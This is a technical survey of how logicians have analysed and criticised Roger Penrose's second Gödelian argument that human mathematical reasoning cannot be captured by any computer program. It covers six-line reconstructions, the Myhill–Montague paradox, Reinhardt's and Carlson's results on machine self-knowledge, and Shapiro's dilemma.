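# Logicians on Roger Penrose's second Gödelian argument: Bringsjord and Xiao, Lindström, Shapiro and later work

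## Penrose's second argument, line by line

In his second argument, which logicians usually call the "new argument", the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose tries to derive from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems that no computer program can match human mathematical reasoning. He published it in 1994 in the book *Shadows of the Mind*. The philosopher John Lucas had given a similar argument in 1961, and Penrose another in 1989. Both met the objection that people cannot in general tell whether a complicated system of axioms is free of contradiction. The second argument does not rely on that ability. Penrose supposes that some program captures everything people can prove, and tries to derive a contradiction from that supposition. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, rates it the most sophisticated and promising argument of its kind, and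 adds that most philosophers and logicians find such arguments unconvincing but do not agree on what is wrong with them.

### Formal systems and the incompleteness theorems

A formal system F consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a computer program could list its theorems one by one. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has the usual logical vocabulary and symbols for zero, successor (the next number up), addition and multiplication. Some of its axioms are simple, such as that zero is not the successor of any number, and that x plus the successor of y is the successor of x + y. The powerful axioms come from induction, which gives a separate axiom for each of infinitely many formulas: if the formula is true of zero, and true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every number. All the formal systems discussed below are strong enough for basic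 arithmetic.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness guarantees consistency, but a consistent system may still prove falsehoods. Penrose also uses a weaker kind of soundness, which concerns only statements that a given computation never halts. He calls these P-sentences, and logicians call them Π₁ sentences.

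Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so numbers can encode them, and a statement about what F proves becomes a statement about numbers. In 1931 Gödel used this to construct, for a given F, a sentence G(F) that is true if and only if F does not prove it. G(F) is a P-sentence, because it amounts to the claim that a program searching the theorems of F for G(F) will search forever.

Suppose F proved G(F). F can check any particular proof, so it would also prove the statement "F proves G(F)". But within F, G(F) is equivalent to the negation of that statement, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G(F), and since G(F) is true exactly when F does not prove it, G(F) is true. This is the half of the first incompleteness theorem that Penrose needs. The other half says that F cannot refute G(F) either. For Gödel's own sentence, this requires a stronger assumption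 than consistency, as Cheng points out, though soundness for all statements is more than enough.

This reasoning is elementary enough for F to carry out, so F proves the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which a consistent F does not do. A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem. PA, for instance, cannot prove Con(PA), the arithmetical sentence that expresses PA's consistency, but stronger systems can. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, describes a hierarchy of such systems. Second-order arithmetic proves Con(PA) but not its own consistency, third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on.

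Artemov (2026) disputes how much this theorem rules out. In *Provability of Consistency*, he argues that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency as the mathematician David Hilbert understood it, that PA can verify consistency in Hilbert's sense, and that this undercuts the older argument of Lucas and Penrose. Penrose's second argument relies on the unprovability of a Gödel sentence, which Artemov does not contest.

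### Mechanism and the older argument

Mechanism, in this debate, is the thesis that the mathematical statements an idealized human mind can prove are exactly the output of some computer program. This drastic idealization ignores mistakes, fatigue, death and everything about the mind except its mathematics. Koellner grants the ideal mind every truth of elementary logic, including truths with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Logicians write K for absolute provability, which means being provable by any means available to an idealized human mind. In this notation, mechanism states that some formal system F has exactly the same theorems as K.

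Gödel concluded in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or human proof can never settle some mathematical questions. To see why, suppose that mechanism is true and that F proves exactly what K covers. Whatever people can prove in the ideal sense is true, so F is sound for all statements. Then G(F) is true and F does not prove it. F does not prove its negation either, because the negation is false. Since F and K coincide, no human proof could decide G(F).

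Gödel believed the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it. He did claim that if people can prove F sound, then F cannot prove everything they can, because they can also prove Con(F). This still allows a system to coincide with K, provided that nobody can ever prove it sound.

Lucas tried to close that gap. Whatever formal system F a mechanist proposes as a description of the mind, Lucas answers with G(F), which F cannot prove and which a human being can supposedly see to be true. But Gödel's reasoning establishes only the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)", and F proves that conditional too, as Stern points out in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*. To do better than F, the human being must also recognise that F is consistent. This is easy for PA. But a system that captured a whole mathematician might be as complex as the brain, as Chalmers (1995) remarks in *Minds,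 Machines, and Mathematics*, and there is no reason to think that anyone could examine it and establish that it is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Hilary Putnam put the objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas's article appeared. It doesn't help to assume that an ideal mind can recognise every consistent system. No program can sort the consistent systems from the inconsistent ones, so the assumption already credits the mind with a power beyond any machine, which is what Lucas set out to prove.

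### Penrose's text

The second argument is in sections 3.16 and 3.23 of *Shadows of the Mind*. Section 3.23 is a dialogue between a human named Albert Imperator and an advanced robot mathematician, which Moravec describes in his review of the book, *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995). Readers mostly missed the argument. Of the nine commentators in the journal *Psyche*'s symposium on the book, only Chalmers discussed it in detail, and Penrose opens his reply, *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* (1996), with some puzzlement that the others had passed over what he considered the core of his case. He also corrects a slip in early printings, which used a sentence Ω(F), expressing a stronger form of consistency, that he had wrongly taken for a P-sentence. G(F) should replace it, and the argument is otherwise unchanged.

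The 1996 reply restates the argument in one paragraph, labelled (A), and most later reconstructions start from it. A mathematician is shown a formal system F. "I am F" is shorthand for the claim that F captures every method of proof open to human beings or, in the terms used here, that F proves exactly what K covers. The mathematician begins, "Though I don't know that I necessarily am F", and then reasons that if "I am F" were true, F would have to be sound, and so would F′, which is F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On the same supposition, G(F′) would therefore be true and F′ would not prove it.

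The mathematician has just perceived that if "I am F" holds, so does G(F′). Penrose continues that "perceptions of this nature would be precisely what F' is supposed to achieve". The mathematician has therefore perceived something beyond the powers of F′, and concludes, "I cannot be F after all". The reasoning does not depend on the choice of F, so it applies to any other system.

The opening disclaimer matters because Chalmers had summarised the argument with a stronger supposition, that I know I am F. Since I also know that I am sound, I know that F and F′ are sound, and hence that G(F′) is true. But I am now in effect F′, which is F together with the knowledge that I am F, and F′ cannot prove G(F′). As Chalmers noted, this refutes only the claim that I know I am F. I might still be F without knowing it. If "know" means "can prove", the result is close to what Gödel had said in 1951, though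 Chalmers thought it would also rule out discovering one's own program empirically, which would be a new result.

Penrose replied that the argument needs only the supposition "I am F". One can prove that if n is odd then n² is odd without knowing whether n is odd. In the same way, the mathematician proves "if I am F, then G(F′)" without knowing whether the first part is true. This conditional causes the trouble, because if the mathematician is in fact F, knowingly or not, then F must prove it too, since F proves everything the mathematician can. If the argument works, it therefore supports the stronger conclusion that the mind does not coincide with any formal system, including one that nobody has identified. Mechanism requires only that some such program exist, so an argument that assumed the mind knew which program it was would not refute mechanism. *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?*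 (Stern 2018) states this caution explicitly for arguments of this type.

### F′ and the conditional

Everything now depends on F′. Let F be PA. The sentence "I am PA" states that the human mind can prove exactly the theorems of PA:

for all x, PA(x) ↔ K(x).

The vocabulary of PA has no word for human proof, so one first adds the symbol K to it. PA′ is then PA with this sentence as a further axiom. The axiom is false, since people have proved Con(PA) and PA does not prove it, so PA′ as a whole is unsound. But PA′ proves no arithmetical statement that PA does not already prove, and it is consistent if PA is. This is because, if one reads K as "PA proves" throughout any proof in PA′, the new axiom becomes the trivial statement that PA proves exactly what PA proves, and the rest of the proof goes through in PA.

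The relation between F and F′ is the hinge of the formal version:

(†) F′ proves φ if and only if F proves "if I am F, then φ".

If F proves "if I am F, then φ", then F′ proves φ, because F′ contains everything in F and has "I am F" as an axiom. Conversely, a proof of φ in F′ can be turned into a proof in F by writing "if I am F, then" in front of every line. Each axiom of F becomes a conditional that F can prove, since F proves its second half. The added axiom becomes "if I am F, then I am F", which is a truth of logic. Where the old proof passed from A and "if A then B" to B, F can make the same step with the prefix in place. The last line is now "if I am F, then φ". Logicians call this the deduction theorem.

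### The six lines

Stern sets out the argument in six lines. Below, K(φ) means that φ is absolutely provable, F(φ) means that F proves φ, and "I am F" abbreviates "for all x, F(x) ↔ K(x)". Besides ordinary logic and Gödel's theorem, the argument uses two principles about absolute provability. (T) is the principle that whatever is absolutely provable holds, or K(φ) → φ. (Nec) is the rule that K(φ) may be inferred from a proof of φ.

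1. I am F → (F(φ) → φ), for every sentence φ. On the supposition, F is sound. If F proves φ, then φ is absolutely provable, because F and K coincide, and by (T) it holds.

2. I am F → (F′(φ) → φ), for every sentence φ. On the same supposition F′ is sound too. If F′ proves φ, then by (†) F proves "if I am F, then φ". By line 1 that conditional holds, and its first half is what has been supposed, so φ holds.

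3. I am F → G(F′). Suppose F′ proved G(F′). By line 2, G(F′) would then hold, and G(F′) holds only if F′ does not prove it. So F′ does not prove it, and G(F′) holds.

4. I am F → not F′(G(F′)). This restates line 3, given how the Gödel sentence is constructed. By (†) it can also be written as a claim about F: if I am F, then F does not prove "if I am F, then G(F′)".

5. K(I am F → G(F′)). Line 3 has just been proved, with no supposition left open, and so by (Nec) it is absolutely provable.

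6. I am F → contradiction. If I am F, then F proves everything that is absolutely provable, and by line 5 this includes "if I am F, then G(F′)". By line 4, F does not prove it. So I am not F.

No line relied on any special feature of F, so the result holds for every formal system, and mechanism is false. Penrose would then have established the first alternative of Gödel's disjunction.

The clash is in F′ in passage (A) and in F in line 6, but by (†) it is the same clash, since F proves the conditional exactly when F′ proves G(F′). A more important difference concerns soundness. Penrose insists that soundness for P-sentences is enough, and G(F′) is a P-sentence. But the step from line 1 to line 2 applies soundness to the sentence "if I am F, then φ", which is about K and is not a P-sentence even when φ is one. In Stern's lines, (T) therefore covers every sentence of the language, including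 those that contain K.

The argument is hard to fault when F is PA. A logician can prove "if I am PA, then G(PA′)" and PA cannot, so the logician is not PA. Lucas's argument would reach the same conclusion, because anyone who understands PA's plain axioms and its induction pattern can see that all of its infinitely many axioms are true. The supposition "I am F" becomes useful when F is a program so vast that nobody could certify it by reading it. Lucas's argument doesn't help in that case. Penrose's argument gets the soundness of F from line 1, which requires confidence in human proof but no inspection of F. Penrose thinks mathematicians can hardly withhold that confidence, because they trust their methods of proof and would have to trust F too if F turned out to be those methods.

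If we grant (T) and (Nec), each line follows. It is less clear whether Penrose's conclusion about minds follows, since a mechanist may deny that human proof is as reliable as line 1 requires, or reject line 5's assumption that reasoning about what one can oneself prove belongs to the mathematics F was supposed to capture. (T) and (Nec) seem plausible separately, but they contradict each other in the unrestricted form used here, so Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, rebuilds the argument around an explicit truth predicate.

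## What the argument assumes about soundness and self-knowledge: Bringsjord and Xiao, and Lindström

Penrose's mathematician begins by admitting to not knowing whether "I am F" is true, but the later steps of the argument may still rely on that knowledge. Checking whether they do requires distinguishing four similar-sounding claims. Soundness here covers all statements, not only P-sentences.

- I am sound: whatever an idealized human mind can prove holds. This is (T), or K(φ) → φ for every sentence φ.
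- I know that I am sound: each of those conditionals is itself absolutely provable, or K(K(φ) → φ).
- If I am F, then F is sound: this is line 1 of the argument, and it leaves open whether I am F.
- F proves its own soundness: for every φ, F proves F(φ) → φ.

No consistent F proves its own soundness. If it did, it would prove in particular that if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since F also refutes 0 = 1, it would then prove that F does not prove 0 = 1. That amounts to Con(F), which a consistent F cannot prove.

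Now suppose that I am F and that I know I am sound. F then proves K(φ) → φ for every φ, where K(φ) means that human beings can prove φ. Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the theorem is about what F can prove, and F is a program spelled out rule by rule. To get from K(φ) → φ to F(φ) → φ, F must also prove "I am F", meaning that F and K coincide.

Penrose gets that premise from F′, which has "I am F" as an axiom. By (Nec), line 2 is absolutely provable. So if I am F, then F proves "if I am F, then F′(φ) → φ", and by (†) F′ proves F′(φ) → φ. F′ therefore proves its own soundness and is inconsistent, but if I am F, it is also sound. This is the contradiction of line 6, reached through the second incompleteness theorem instead of through G(F′). The mathematician identifies the mind with F only inside F′, as a supposition. So a critic cannot just accuse Penrose of confusing being F with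 knowing that one is F, but must find where the supposition turns into knowledge or reject one of the principles about K.

### Three alleged fallacies

Bringsjord (2000) makes blunter charges in *A Refutation of Penrose's Godelian Case Against Artificial Intelligence*. Bringsjord also published a journal article with H. Xiao that year, *A refutation of Penrose's new Godelian case against the computational conception of mind*. According to the abstract of the first work, the core argument of chapters 2 and 3 of *Shadows of the Mind* leaves premises unstated, and formalizing it reveals many technical defects. Bringsjord alleges that, apart from these defects, the argument at best denies the antecedent, begs the question or equivocates. The abstract does not identify the lines of the book's argument where these fallacies occur. On the version in Penrose's 1996 reply, Bringsjord says there only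 that it also fails and that it repeats Lucas.

The distinction matters because the book contains more than one argument. In Chapter 2, Penrose argues for what he calls conclusion G, that mathematicians do not find truths using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Penrose (1996) says that this "bare" Gödelian case, rather than the second argument, is the real reason to doubt that computation could explain the mind. He also notes that none of his nine commentators disputed G.

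Denying the antecedent means arguing from "if p, then q" and "not p" to "not q". Someone would commit this fallacy by reasoning that mechanism would be true if mathematicians used a knowably sound algorithm, that they use no such algorithm, and that mechanism is therefore false. The conclusion doesn't follow because they might be using an algorithm whose soundness nobody can know. Penrose's second argument instead derives a contradiction from the supposition "I am F" and then rejects that supposition, which is a valid way to argue.

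It is fair to accuse anyone who assumes that the mind can recognise every consistent system of begging the question. That accusation is harder to make against the second argument, because neither (T) nor (Nec) mentions machines, and a mechanist could find both attractive.

Equivocation comes closest. The logician Solomon Feferman pointed out that *Shadows* uses "sound" in two senses, sometimes for P-sentences only and sometimes for all statements. Penrose conceded this but held that the narrow sense was enough for his Gödelian arguments. It is not enough for the six-line version, because line 2 also needs soundness for a sentence about K. Reading "sound" narrowly in line 1 and broadly in line 2 is equivocation. Reading it broadly in both lines removes the fallacy but requires stronger premises.

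As for the comparison with Lucas, it fits conclusion G much better than passage (A), which needs no independent check that F is consistent.

Per Lindström, who examined the second argument in a 2001 article, "Penrose's new argument", reached a more cautious verdict. In the abstract of a follow-up note, *Remarks on Penrose's "New Argument"* (2006), he writes that logicians commonly agree that the argument is inconclusive, but that the exact reason is less clear. The note continues a discussion with Shapiro, who suspected in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003) that the premises contradict each other. The abstract does not give Lindström's answer.

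Stern cites the 2001 article on two points. The first is that it is implausible that a mind could recognise the consistency of every system. The second is that mechanism can mean either that the mind has the same output as some program or that it works the way some particular program works. Penrose attacks the claim about output. If he refuted it, the claim about workings would also be false, since a mind that worked like a program would have a program's output. But many different programs can list the same theorems, so knowing everything people can prove would still not show which program, if any, produces the proofs.

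### Being a machine without knowing which

A person can have blood type B, and know that everybody has some blood type, without knowing that theirs is B. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf replied to Lucas that a mind could likewise be a machine without knowing which one. Even if I had the program that matches my powers of proof in front of me and understood every instruction in it, I might have no proof that its infinite list of theorems is the same as mine.

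William Reinhardt formalized this in the 1980s. He worked in epistemic arithmetic, which extends the language of arithmetic with an operator K for what an ideal reasoner can know or prove. In this setting, a machine "knows" a statement if the statement is one of its theorems. He showed that "I am F" is consistent but becomes inconsistent when combined with "I know that I am F".

The inconsistency arises only if the machine also knows that it is sound. Suppose it knows this and knows that it is F. Then it proves both K(φ) → φ and the equivalence of K(φ) and F(φ), so it proves F(φ) → φ. Since the machine is F, F has proved its own soundness, which no consistent system can do.

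The machine can know its own program if it does not have to know that it is sound. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) constructs such a machine. Its program, number e, lists everything that follows from three groups of axioms: the axioms of PA; the usual axioms about knowledge, except the one that whatever is known is true; and, for each sentence φ, an axiom that the machine knows φ if and only if program e lists φ. The axioms can refer to e because, by a standard result, a program can make use of its own code number. The resulting machine knows only truths and knows exactly which program it is, but it cannot know that it knows only truths.

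The opposite combination was much harder to establish. Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could know its own soundness and also know that it was some machine, provided it did not know which. He called this the strong mechanistic thesis. More exactly, for each formula φ(x), the machine knows that some program lists exactly those numbers x for which the machine knows φ(x). If φ(x) is "computation number x never halts", the machine knows that some program lists exactly the computations it knows never halt, but it does not know which program.

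Carlson proved the conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000). His proof divides knowledge into levels and needs transfinite induction, which extends ordinary induction beyond the natural numbers. The induction goes just past an infinite ordinal called the first epsilon number. *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013) gives a more elementary proof of a weaker result, using induction only up to ω·ω, the length of infinitely many copies of the natural numbers placed end to end.

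These theorems support Benacerraf's point, and Stern cites them as showing that mechanism cannot be refuted in a very natural framework without further assumptions. But they do not identify a mistake in Penrose's six lines. In epistemic arithmetic, K is an operator on sentences, like "not", so one cannot write "for all x, F(x) ↔ K(x)", with x ranging over all sentences. "I am F" has to be stated separately for each φ, so no single sentence can serve as the new axiom of F′ or as the first half of line 3. Stern notes that the same restriction excludes the self-referential sentences that cause paradox. A defender of Penrose can therefore accept everything Reinhardt and Carlson proved and maintain that the argument needs a richer language.

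### A shorter derivation

In that richer language, Stern considers a version of the argument that drops (Nec), which removes its conflict with (T). The new version keeps line 3, "if I am F, then G(F′)", and line 4, that if I am F, then F does not prove that conditional. Line 5 is now that F proves the conditional, rather than that the conditional is absolutely provable, and it follows that I am not F. The justification comes from Löb's derivability conditions, three rules about what a system can prove about its own proofs. As Cheng states them, the first is that if a system proves φ, it also proves that it proves φ. The second is that it proves that its theorems are closed under the step from A and "if A then B" to B. The third is that it can prove the first rule about itself.

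But these rules apply to a conditional that F has proved, and we have only proved this one ourselves. To infer that F has proved it, we must already be reasoning in F and know that we are. Stern concludes that the shorter derivation shows only that I cannot both be F and know that I am F. It does not rule out a system F that coincides with K.

An artificial case shows the gap. Imagine a mathematician whose powers of proof are exactly those of PA, in a language that includes K but with no special axioms about it. For this mathematician "I am PA" is true, and so is (T), since PA proves only truths, though the mathematician can prove neither. Line 3 is therefore true as well, and we can prove it from outside. But PA cannot prove it, because our proof used (T), and PA has no axiom that everything K covers is true. Line 5 is therefore false, and no contradiction follows.

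The original six lines avoid this difficulty by using K and (Nec), which carry the conditional over to F whether or not we know which system F is. Penrose thus has one version of the argument that works for an unidentified F but relies on (T) and (Nec) together, and another that relies on a consistent set of principles but works only for an F we recognise as ourselves.

### Trust in one's own methods

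Penrose defends line 1 by appealing to mathematicians' trust in their own methods of proof. He writes that the purpose of such methods is that "they instil belief". This is a good reason to accept "if I am F, then F is sound", and most mathematicians would probably accept "I am sound" for the same reason.

Line 5 needs more than trust, because K stands for proof, and trusting a method does not prove that it never leads to a falsehood. Stanisław Krajewski, in an essay in Studia Semiotyczne's *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), counts our inability to prove our own consistency among the genuine consequences of Gödel's theorems. If trust falls short of proof, we are in the position of the mathematician who is PA: (T) may be true of us, but we cannot apply (Nec) to conclusions drawn from it. If trust does count as a kind of proof, then F must include it, and Carlson's theorem shows that, at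 least in epistemic arithmetic, a machine can do so. Carlson's machine knows that whatever it knows is true, so trust in one's own methods does not by itself distinguish a mathematician from a machine.

Penrose replies separately to the suggestion that we might be a program without knowing which one. He grants that people may follow an unknowable algorithm, or may know the algorithm but not its role in their thinking, and asks whether either is plausible. He thinks mathematicians are "really doing what they think they are doing", so all their procedures should be knowable. He means the principles that mathematicians share, not the algorithm of one person's brain. But "I am F" means that F proves *exactly* what humans can prove. Mathematicians may recognise each principle they use, such as induction, and still be unable to establish that a given list of them is complete.

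Penrose argues against an algorithm too complicated to recognise by asking where it could have come from. It would have to settle questions that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for mathematics, cannot, and such questions played no part in the survival of our remote ancestors. Penrose thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity is not computational. A mechanist can agree that the capacity is general and reply that a program can be general too. Penrose claims only that the unrecognisable algorithm is very far-fetched, not that it is logically impossible. His evolutionary argument therefore gives the mechanist a reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists, whereas the second argument was supposed to derive a contradiction.

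## Self-reference and the contradiction in the premises: Chalmers, McCullough and Shapiro

Penrose rejects the supposition "I am F" because it leads to a contradiction. That is a good reason only if the contradiction depends on the supposition. Apart from logic and Gödel's theorem, the six lines use two principles: (T), or K(φ) → φ, and (Nec), which lets us infer K(φ) once we have proved φ. The logicians John Myhill (1960) and Richard Montague (1963) showed that two principles of this form contradict each other.

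### The Myhill–Montague result

The proof needs a sentence G that is equivalent to "G is not absolutely provable". A sentence cannot contain a full quotation of itself, but it can refer to itself through code numbers. Let A(x) be the formula "if we put the number x in place of the variable in formula number x, the resulting sentence is not absolutely provable". This formula has a code number of its own, n. Let G be A(n). G is then about the sentence we get by putting n in place of the variable in formula number n. Formula number n is A(x), so that sentence is A(n), which is G itself. Elementary arithmetic can verify this, and the rest is short:

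1. G ↔ ¬K(G), by the construction of G.
2. K(G) → G, by (T).
3. K(G) → ¬K(G), from 1 and 2.
4. ¬K(G), since 3 rules out K(G).
5. G, from 1 and 4.
6. K(G), by (Nec), because we have just proved G.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. As Stern states the theorem, Robinson arithmetic (roughly PA without induction) is enough for the proof.

These six lines do not assume mechanism. No formal system F appears in them, and they do not require that a program be able to list what K covers. Since anything follows from a contradiction, (T) and (Nec) yield "I am not F" for every F, but they also yield "I am F". The six lines are valid, but they give no reason to prefer either conclusion.

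(T) and (Nec) together demand of K what Gödel's theorem denies to any consistent F, namely a proof of its own soundness.

Line 2 of Penrose's argument applies (T) to sentences that contain K, and line 5 applies (Nec) to another such sentence. A defender who wants to exclude G as a trick sentence of no mathematical interest therefore has to say which sentences about K remain, and show that the argument needs only those.

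### A contradiction from belief in one's own consistency

Chalmers reached a similar result from weaker assumptions, using a derivation that Daryl McCullough, another contributor to the *Psyche* symposium, had suggested. It concerns a reasoner who knows elementary arithmetic and can think about its own beliefs. B(φ) means that the reasoner believes φ, and ⊢ φ means that it can "unassailably" assert φ. "False" stands for any plain contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The first four lines are assumptions:

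1. If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ B(φ).
2. ⊢ if B(φ) and B(φ → ψ), then B(ψ).
3. ⊢ B(φ) → B(B(φ)).
4. ⊢ ¬B(false). The reasoner asserts its own consistency.
5. ⊢ G ↔ ¬B(G), for a sentence G constructed as before.
6. ⊢ B(G) → B(¬B(G)), from 5, 1 and 2.
7. ⊢ B(G) → B(B(G)), from 3.
8. ⊢ B(G) → B(false). By 6 and 7, believing G brings with it belief in both B(G) and its negation, and 2 does the rest.
9. ⊢ B(false) → B(G), because everything follows from a contradiction.
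10. ⊢ G ↔ ¬B(false), from 5, 8 and 9.
11. ⊢ B(G). Lines 4 and 10 give ⊢ G, and 1 gives ⊢ B(G).
12. ⊢ B(false), from 8 and 11. (The published text cites the wrong lines here.)

Line 12 contradicts line 4. The first three assumptions are Löb's conditions applied to belief. The result is in effect Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for a reasoner that need not be a program. The derivation requires the reasoner to believe that it is consistent, but does not require its beliefs to be true.

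Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption. We may well be sound, but "we cannot know unassailably that we are sound". Chalmers admits that the derivation does not force this choice, because one could give up one of the first three conditions instead. Penrose can hardly give up the first, since it is the same as (Nec) and line 5 of his argument depends on it.

Chalmers's conclusion is still a little too general, because Carlson's machine knows that it is sound, in a language that excludes such self-referential sentences. The conclusion applies to reasoners who can use arithmetic to reason about their own beliefs. Penrose's mathematician is one of them, since "I am F" is a statement about all the sentences the mathematician can prove.

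### Noncomputable minds

McCullough (1995) takes the point further in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, starting with the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If all of Penrose's unassailable beliefs are true, this sentence is not among them, and so it is true. Penrose can follow that reasoning, so if he unassailably believes that he is sound, he will come to believe the sentence unassailably too, which would make the sentence false and Penrose unsound.

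A thought experiment makes this more concrete. Probes in a subject's brain light a "yes" lamp or a "no" lamp according to what the subject believes, and the experimenter asks whether the "no" lamp will flash. If the subject comes to believe that it won't, it flashes. If the subject's beliefs are sound, the right answer is "no", but the subject cannot believe it without being wrong. Thinking harder would not help the subject, and neither would having a brain that no computer could simulate.

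McCullough also gives a mathematical example, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with every true statement of arithmetic added as an axiom. No program can list the axioms of this theory, but its theorems can be defined in the language of set theory, which is all Gödel's construction requires. If the theory is sound, it has a true Gödel sentence that it cannot prove.

Suppose, then, that science one day produces a mathematical theory of the brain, with a formula that picks out the statements an idealized human brain would find unassailable. Whether or not a program could compute those statements, the formula yields a Gödel sentence for human beings. If we must believe in our own soundness, we must believe that sentence, and we reach the same contradiction again. McCullough infers that either we cannot be certain of our soundness or no mathematical theory can describe the mind. Penrose wants neither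 conclusion. He holds that science can explain the mind through a physics that goes beyond computation, but the same reasoning would rule out that explanation as well as a computational one.

McCullough imagines how a careful mathematician could fall into inconsistency this way. The mathematician starts with PA, adds its Gödel sentence, adds the Gödel sentence of the new system, and continues through infinitely many such systems and beyond. Each step looks as safe as the last, but trusting each system doesn't prove that the practice as a whole is safe. If the mathematician formalizes the whole practice, including the step from accepting a system to accepting its Gödel sentence, the resulting system proves its own Gödel sentence and is therefore inconsistent.

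### Restricting assertions to P-sentences

Penrose accepts that such arguments reach beyond computation, and points out that he had already mentioned this in section 7.9 of *Shadows*. He draws a different lesson from the paradox, which is that a system can trust itself as long as it limits the kind of statement it asserts. His example is an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle, which asserts all true P-sentences and nothing else. In its "internal musings" it may reflect that everything it asserts is true. No contradiction follows, because the sentence G that would cause one is not a P-sentence. A P-sentence claims that a computation never halts, whereas if the oracle withholds a P-sentence, some computation does halt.

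The example refutes the claim that self-trust is always inconsistent. However, the oracle does not assert its trust in itself. If K covers only what the oracle asserts, K does not cover the statement that the oracle is sound, and (Nec) cannot be applied to anything derived from that statement.

This undermines two of the six lines. Line 2 needs soundness for conditionals that begin "if I am F", which are not P-sentences, and line 5 includes one of them among the absolutely provable sentences. Stern notes that extending the restriction from P-sentences to all sentences of arithmetic solves neither problem.

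Penrose also suggests repeating the argument at higher levels of arithmetic, with statements more complex than P-sentences, and observes that the paradoxical sentence always falls just outside the chosen class. The conditional in line 5 also falls outside each class, because K belongs to no level of arithmetic.

### The version in section 3.16

Section 3.16 of *Shadows* is more careful than passage (A). The robot mathematicians there may think about anything, but only P-sentences count as their output. Besides the P-sentences they assert outright, Penrose collects a second list, which I call Q (his Q_M(M)), of those they assert on the hypothesis that they run a particular program M. A P-sentence S is on Q if the robot would unassailably assert "if I run M, then S". Only S goes on the list, so Q contains only P-sentences even though the conditional is not one.

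McCullough explains that this arrangement allows for the possibility that a mathematician might learn from a brain scan, and not by reasoning, which program they run. A system that described only their reasoning would lack that information, but the larger system includes whatever follows from it.

Suppose that I run M. My assertions would then depend on a program, so a program can list Q, and Q has a Gödel sentence G(Q), which is a P-sentence. If my reasoning from the hypothesis is sound, everything on Q is true, so G(Q) is true and not on Q. But I have just shown that if I run M, then G(Q) holds, which puts G(Q) on Q. This is a contradiction, so I do not run M.

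The Myhill–Montague proof does not apply to this version. It would need a self-referential P-sentence about what I can assert, and such a sentence exists only if a program can list my assertions, which is the point in dispute. We can also check directly that the premises are consistent. Suppose Penrose's oracle asserts the true P-sentences and every conditional of the form "if I run M, then S". The oracle runs no program, so the first half of each conditional is false, which makes the conditional true. The oracle therefore asserts every truth of these two kinds and nothing false. In this version, unlike in the six lines, the contradiction depends on the supposition that I am a program.

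The difficulty now lies in the claim that my reasoning from the hypothesis is sound. I must know that this claim is true, because G(Q) gets onto Q only if I unassailably assert "if I run M, then G(Q)", and I reached that conditional by relying on the soundness of all my other assertions of the same form. The restriction to P-sentences limits which sentences appear on Q, but I need to know the soundness of the conditionals that put them there, and those conditionals are about my own program.

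A mechanist can deny that I know my conditional assertions are sound. If I am a sound program, the same reasoning in reverse shows that I cannot prove them sound, however much I trust them. The imaginary mathematician whose powers are those of PA is in that position. The oracle shows that the premises could be true of something, but the oracle was noncomputable from the start.

Penrose could reply that it would be strange to trust one's proofs in general but not those that begin "if I run M". However, his reason for trust, that methods of proof instil belief, applies to all proofs, and unrestricted trust of the unassailable kind produced the contradiction. He needs to explain why knowledge of one's own soundness extends to exactly these conditionals. In his 1996 reply, he compares the restriction to the one that keeps mathematicians from reasoning about the set of all sets. This explains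 why there must be some limit, but not why the limit should be where his argument needs it.

### Shapiro's dilemma

Stewart Shapiro states the difficulty in general terms in a 2003 article. Penrose's new argument seems to use a truth predicate and a knowability predicate (the K of this discussion) that are type-free, meaning that they apply to every sentence, including sentences containing those predicates. If it does, its premises are inconsistent. Shapiro argues that the usual ways of restricting the predicates either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or presuppose something a mechanist can reject. Koellner agrees that the argument requires both predicates to be type-free.

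The restriction to arithmetic falls on the first horn of the dilemma, and so does the classic remedy for paradoxes of self-reference, a hierarchy of predicates. The hierarchy would replace K with K₀, which applies only to sentences of arithmetic, K₁, which also applies to sentences containing K₀, and so on. No sentence could then deny its own provability, because K₀ does not apply to sentences that contain K₀.

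But the supposition "I am F" must now concern a particular level. Suppose F proves exactly what K₀ covers. The conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)" contains K₀, so it can be provable only in the sense of K₁. By line 4, F does not prove it, and there is no longer any reason why F should. If we start again with a system that matches K₁, the new conditional belongs to K₂. Stern, following Shapiro, observes that the problem recurs at every level and we never reach the desired conclusion. Nor can we suppose that one program matches all the levels, because that statement would refer to every K in the hierarchy and would have no level of its own.

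A more selective approach would keep a single K and withhold (T) and (Nec) only from paradoxical sentences. Philosophers have found it very hard to separate paradoxical sentences from harmless ones, and Stern adds a difficulty specific to Penrose. If the restricted (T) and (Nec) are to be axioms of the system that supposedly matches the mind, a program must be able to tell which sentences they cover. No program can do this under the more promising ways of separating the sentences. A mechanist has no reason to grant that the mind can recognise the harmless sentences anyway, because that would assume an ability beyond any machine. Someone would also still have to show that the conditional in line 5 is harmless.

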